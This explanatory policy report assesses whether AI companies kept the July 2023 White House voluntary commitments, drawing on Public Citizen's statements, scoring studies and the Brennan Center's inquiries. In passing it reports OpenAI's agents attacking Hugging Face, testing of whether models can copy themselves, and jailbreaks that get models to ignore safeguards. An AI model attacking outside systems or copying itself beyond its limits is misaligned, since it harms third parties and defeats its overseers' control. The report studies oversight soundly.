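New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Under both the July commitments and deception law, outsiders often can't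 tell whether a company has kept its word, and the audits address this weakness.

No federal statute imposes these duties. The September 2026 accord isn't law either, though Rugaber and colleagues quote its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". The accord itself is not legally enforceable, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* noted, but a signer that told customers it had an independent auditor when it had none would be making much the same kind of false claim as the Safe Harbor companies.

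The FTC has also used deception law to argue, in a proposed policy statement, that federal law overrides state requirements that would force a company to deceive its users, as PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* explains. On this view, a company deceives its customers if a state law makes it alter its system's answers at the expense of accuracy and it still markets the system as putting accuracy first. The argument threatens laws like Colorado's, which covers discrimination by AI systems, but is much harder to apply to SB 53, because publishing a safety framework doesn't change a model's answers.

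## Whether the commitments were kept

Public Citizen appears never to have audited the July 2023 commitments. It often criticized AI companies and voluntary regulation from October 2023 to December 2026, but in its main statements from those years it did not accuse any signer of breaking a specific one of the eight commitments.

Public Citizen has claimed, in stronger and stronger terms, that self-regulation does not work. This is broader than claiming that the companies broke these promises, which somebody could test against the text. Self-regulation could fail even if every signer had kept its word, because the promises might have covered the wrong things or missed companies that never signed.

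### Public Citizen's statements, 2023 to 2026

In Public Citizen's response to Biden's October 2023 executive order, Weissman said that White House measures were "no substitute for agency regulation and legislative action". The alternative, he said, was to let a handful of corporations determine the future. He was pleased that the order placed "affirmative duties" on companies to test the safety of their products. He didn't mention that seven companies had promised such testing three months earlier.

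Public Citizen gave its warmest response to a voluntary pledge in February 2024, when 20 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an accord against deceptive AI content in elections. In the group's *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI*, Lisa Gilbert, then its executive vice president, said it was "happy to see" the companies act, but "Committing to self-police will help, but it's not enough." She also asked companies to promise to withhold technology that posed major risks to elections, especially text-to-video tools, until adequate safeguards existed, and to support pending laws on political deepfakes. Public Citizen was then still seeking better voluntary commitments alongside binding rules.

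In May 2024 four senators published a roadmap for AI policy. Weissman thought it identified the key issues but endorsed few specific bills. In Public Citizen's *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act*, he said the test was whether Congress would restrain AI corporations, and he called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false dichotomy". He didn't discuss the companies' commitments or whether they were keeping them.

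The argument shifted to state laws in 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Public Citizen (2025) told a House subcommittee in May that this would create a regulatory vacuum, since Congress had no bill, timeline or plan for replacing the state laws. In June two senators cut the period to five years and added exceptions for laws on matters such as child protection. J.B. Branch, the group's Big Tech accountability advocate, called the new text a "Trojan horse" in Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025). Branch objected that another clause barred enforcement of any state law that placed an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems, which could cancel the exceptions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 the next day to remove the moratorium on state laws.

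By September the group no longer described self-policing as a help. "The time for voluntary guidelines and industry self-regulation is over," Branch wrote in Public Citizen's *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* (2025). Some of the measures Branch requested, including mandatory labels and watermarks on AI content, would have created legal requirements on subjects that the July 2023 commitments covered. Others, such as independent audits of high-risk systems, went further. The harms Branch cited as the reason for these measures, among them chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves or others, did not violate anything specific in the July text.

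In *From Principles to Policy*, testimony to a House committee that December, Branch (2025) said that supporters of preempting state laws "seem to believe in voluntary corporate promises", and argued that two decades of harm from social media should have taught Congress not to take the industry's promises at face value. The analogy is fair as far as it goes, but Branch did not examine the AI companies' own record on the July 2023 commitments. Branch also cited polling in which 82% of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. The source was a news story from 9 August 2023, less than three weeks after the White House announcement, so the poll is not evidence of how the companies behaved afterwards.

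In 2026 the Trump administration proposed a legislative framework that would override state AI laws. Weissman said in Public Citizen's *Trump Releases ‘Disgraceful’ AI Framework to Serve Big Tech* that this would leave the US with effectively no AI regulation except rules on nonconsensual intimate deepfakes. Then, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, dozens of technology companies announced a new voluntary safety alliance. In response, Branch said in Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* that the incident should end "the illusion that voluntary industry initiatives are a substitute for government oversight". The statement's title makes a stronger claim than Branch did, since voluntary initiatives could be a poor substitute for oversight and still do some good, as Gilbert had thought in 2024.

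Public Citizen continued to criticize AI companies through the autumn. Its *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others of fighting to weaken or block safeguards while signing a letter warning about AI's dangers. After OpenAI disclosed six more incidents involving its models, Public Citizen's *Big Tech's Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigation* called for civil and criminal investigations.

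On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The first four companies had signed the July 2023 commitments. In a newsletter that Sommer (2026) reposted, Public Citizen said the companies must pause development of the most dangerous systems until there are enforceable safety standards. This revives the group's 2023 proposal for a moratorium on deployment, but the group now wants a judge to impose it and wants it to cover development as well as release.

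The newsletter quotes Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general who represents the plaintiffs, as saying that it is illegal for a company to develop and release products it knows are unsafe. Under this theory, a company could lose the case even if it had kept all eight commitments.

### The first anniversary

In July 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signers what they had done about each of the July 2023 commitments, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found evidence of technical measures, such as red-teaming and watermarking, and of spending on safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report problems, and publishing reports. According to Hindi's *Hickok* (2024), Merve Hickok, a University of Michigan lecturer whom the magazine quoted, judged the companies "nowhere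 near" developing safe and trustworthy AI, and she wanted the United States to impose regulation.

Another anniversary review, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, relied heavily on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounty programs, but these excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The commitment was so vague that even a program with large exclusions arguably satisfied it.

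Stein-Perlman also alleged some outright failures. OpenAI's bounty program excluded problems with its models, and Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which might be a precursor to self-copying. The bounty complaint looks more serious, because the promise was about unsafe behavior by AI systems. The testing complaint is harder to judge, because the scope clause may have exempted a company whose best model trailed the frontier.

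The review also cited a *Washington Post* report in which an OpenAI whistleblower said the company had squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," the whistleblower said. If accurate, this account is damning, but it doesn't clearly show a breach, because the July text sets no minimum length or thoroughness for testing.

### Scoring sixteen companies

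Wang and colleagues made the most systematic check. They scored all 16 signers, including those that joined later, on 30 yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 scores. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, journalism or outside analysis. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship model.

The promise to "empower" trust and safety teams shows how the scoring worked. A company got the point if it identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection got the point because they had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and had let their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, did not. In OpenAI's case, this means only that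 the scorers found no company document that met their test, and OpenAI may still have had a trust and safety team with real power.

Two of the researchers scored every pair separately, and all four discussed the disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. If two careful readers with a shared rubric disagree on about a quarter of the answers, a company can easily believe it has complied when its critics believe it hasn't.

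The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored as follows:

| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 20 | 66.7% |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% |
| Inflection | 11 | 36.7% |

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%. The eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13.3%. Wang and colleagues give the average for all 16 as 54% in the abstract of the published version and 53.3% in the results.

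Companies scored worst on model weight security. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Inflection from the original seven, and none got full marks. The abstract gives an average of 17% and the results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with the other numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, which leaves one each for Google and Amazon. The total is eight points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

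The average score for labeling was much higher, at 92.2%, partly because companies that made no audio or visual models got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%, still the best result for any commitment when automatic points are excluded. Many of those companies followed an industry standard for recording where a file came from, and most sat on the steering committee of the body that develops it.

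### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they didn't find enough public evidence. A company that scored zero might have done nothing, done the work without disclosing it, published evidence that the search missed, or had little reason to do the work because it mostly didn't develop models. For every commitment except public reporting, a company could score zero and still be in full compliance.

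This matters most for model weights, because companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret. The 11 scores of zero therefore don't show that those companies left their weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could undermine security, but point out that at least one company had publicly met each indicator. Anthropic, for instance, had disclosed that it had an insider risk program without giving details that would help an insider. Other companies could probably do the same.

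A lack of public information is stronger evidence of inaction for bug bounties, where companies averaged 34.4% and eight scored zero. A company gains nothing by hiding a bounty program, because the reward can't attract outsiders who don't know about it. If a thorough search finds no program that covers a company's AI systems, the company probably doesn't have one.

A missing disclosure is even stronger evidence of a breach when the commitment is to report publicly, because failing to publish itself breaks that commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market them. But OpenAI, which scored highest overall, missed the indicators for reporting its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses. The July text says reports should include limitations. This is about as close as the study comes to showing that one of the original seven companies broke a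 promise, although the scorers might have missed a document or applied a stricter standard than the White House would have.

A point can also give a company too much credit. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child protection organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, whatever else the company was doing. OpenAI got both points for bounties five months after Stein-Perlman complained that its program excluded problems with its models. Either OpenAI had changed the program or the scorers were more lenient than Stein-Perlman.

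### Asking the companies

By November 2024, the companies said they were working to fulfill the commitments, while former employees and board members of major AI companies were warning lawmakers (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies to ask what they had done. It asked those that had signed both the July 2023 commitments and the 2024 elections accord about both.

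The Brennan Center (2025) published the replies, which show that a company's own account may not settle whether it kept a commitment. Google went through the July commitments one at a time. Under model weights, it described its general security framework and an industry coalition it had helped to found, but did not say whether it had an insider threat program or limited access to the weights to staff who needed it, as it had specifically promised. Under information sharing, it listed mostly joint projects, such as a safety benchmark and a program to widen access to AI research, and gave no example of warning anyone about a dangerous capability. Amazon wrote about red-teaming, watermarks and the encryption of customers' data, but did not mention model weights. Both companies may have kept the promise about weights, but an outsider couldn't tell from their replies.

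In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center rated the elections accord that Gilbert had welcomed, not the July commitments. By then the accord had 27 signers and eight commitments of its own. The center drew on three opportunities for companies to report: a senator's letter, an update on the accord's website and its own request. On average, the companies that responded addressed 66.4% of the commitments. About 85% of the signers gave the senator some information, but only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center.

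Those figures measure what companies chose to talk about. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that its reviewers assumed good faith and did not check the claims independently. The true record could therefore be worse than the ratings if companies exaggerated, or better if they left things out. But the accord included a promise of transparency to the public, so silence is harder to excuse than under most of the July commitments. The center concluded that voluntary commitments can encourage responsible practices but cannot replace enforceable regulation, which is almost exactly what Gilbert had said when the companies signed.

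No newer study appears to have scored the July 2023 commitments, so the record stops at the end of 2024, before the companies released any of their current models.

### How much of the group's judgment the record supports

Branch's advice not to take the industry's promises at face value is well supported. Wang and colleagues, the Brennan Center and the July 2024 reviewers all had trouble finding out what companies had done. Grant Fergusson of EPIC told Transformer that even when companies said they had red-teamed their models comprehensively, outsiders did not know the results or exactly what the companies had tested for.

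The claim that self-regulation can't work has less support. Even on a rubric that rewards minimal steps, the companies would not have averaged 69% if they had ignored their promises. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly covered all the listed dangers in their red-teaming, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the government, but the July text included both steps and these two companies took them.

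It is harder to say whether the companies acted because of the pledge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original seven scored higher than the September group because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of the 69% reflects what the companies would have done anyway, and the study is weaker evidence than it first seems for Gilbert's view that self-policing helps. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so there is no baseline for comparison.

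Branch's examples from 2026 don't show that the companies broke the July commitments either. The testing promise did not cover the experimental models behind the Hugging Face attack. Branch's other example was the large number of nonconsensual deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which never signed the commitments. These cases are better evidence that the commitments had gaps. A law could cover unreleased models and bind xAI without Musk's agreement.

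Public Citizen's underlying claim is that binding rules would protect the public better than promises do. None of the reviews tests this, because none compares the signers with similar companies under binding rules. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was little evidence yet on the strengths and weaknesses of either approach.

They also recommended, without calling for legislation, that future commitments be more precise, fit each company's role and let the public verify them, for example by requiring a report after six months on what the company had done about each promise. The Brennan Center proposed that signers of any future elections accord pay into a common fund for independent audits. Changes like these could remove much of the reviewers' difficulty verifying the commitments, though a company that disliked the auditors' findings could still withdraw.
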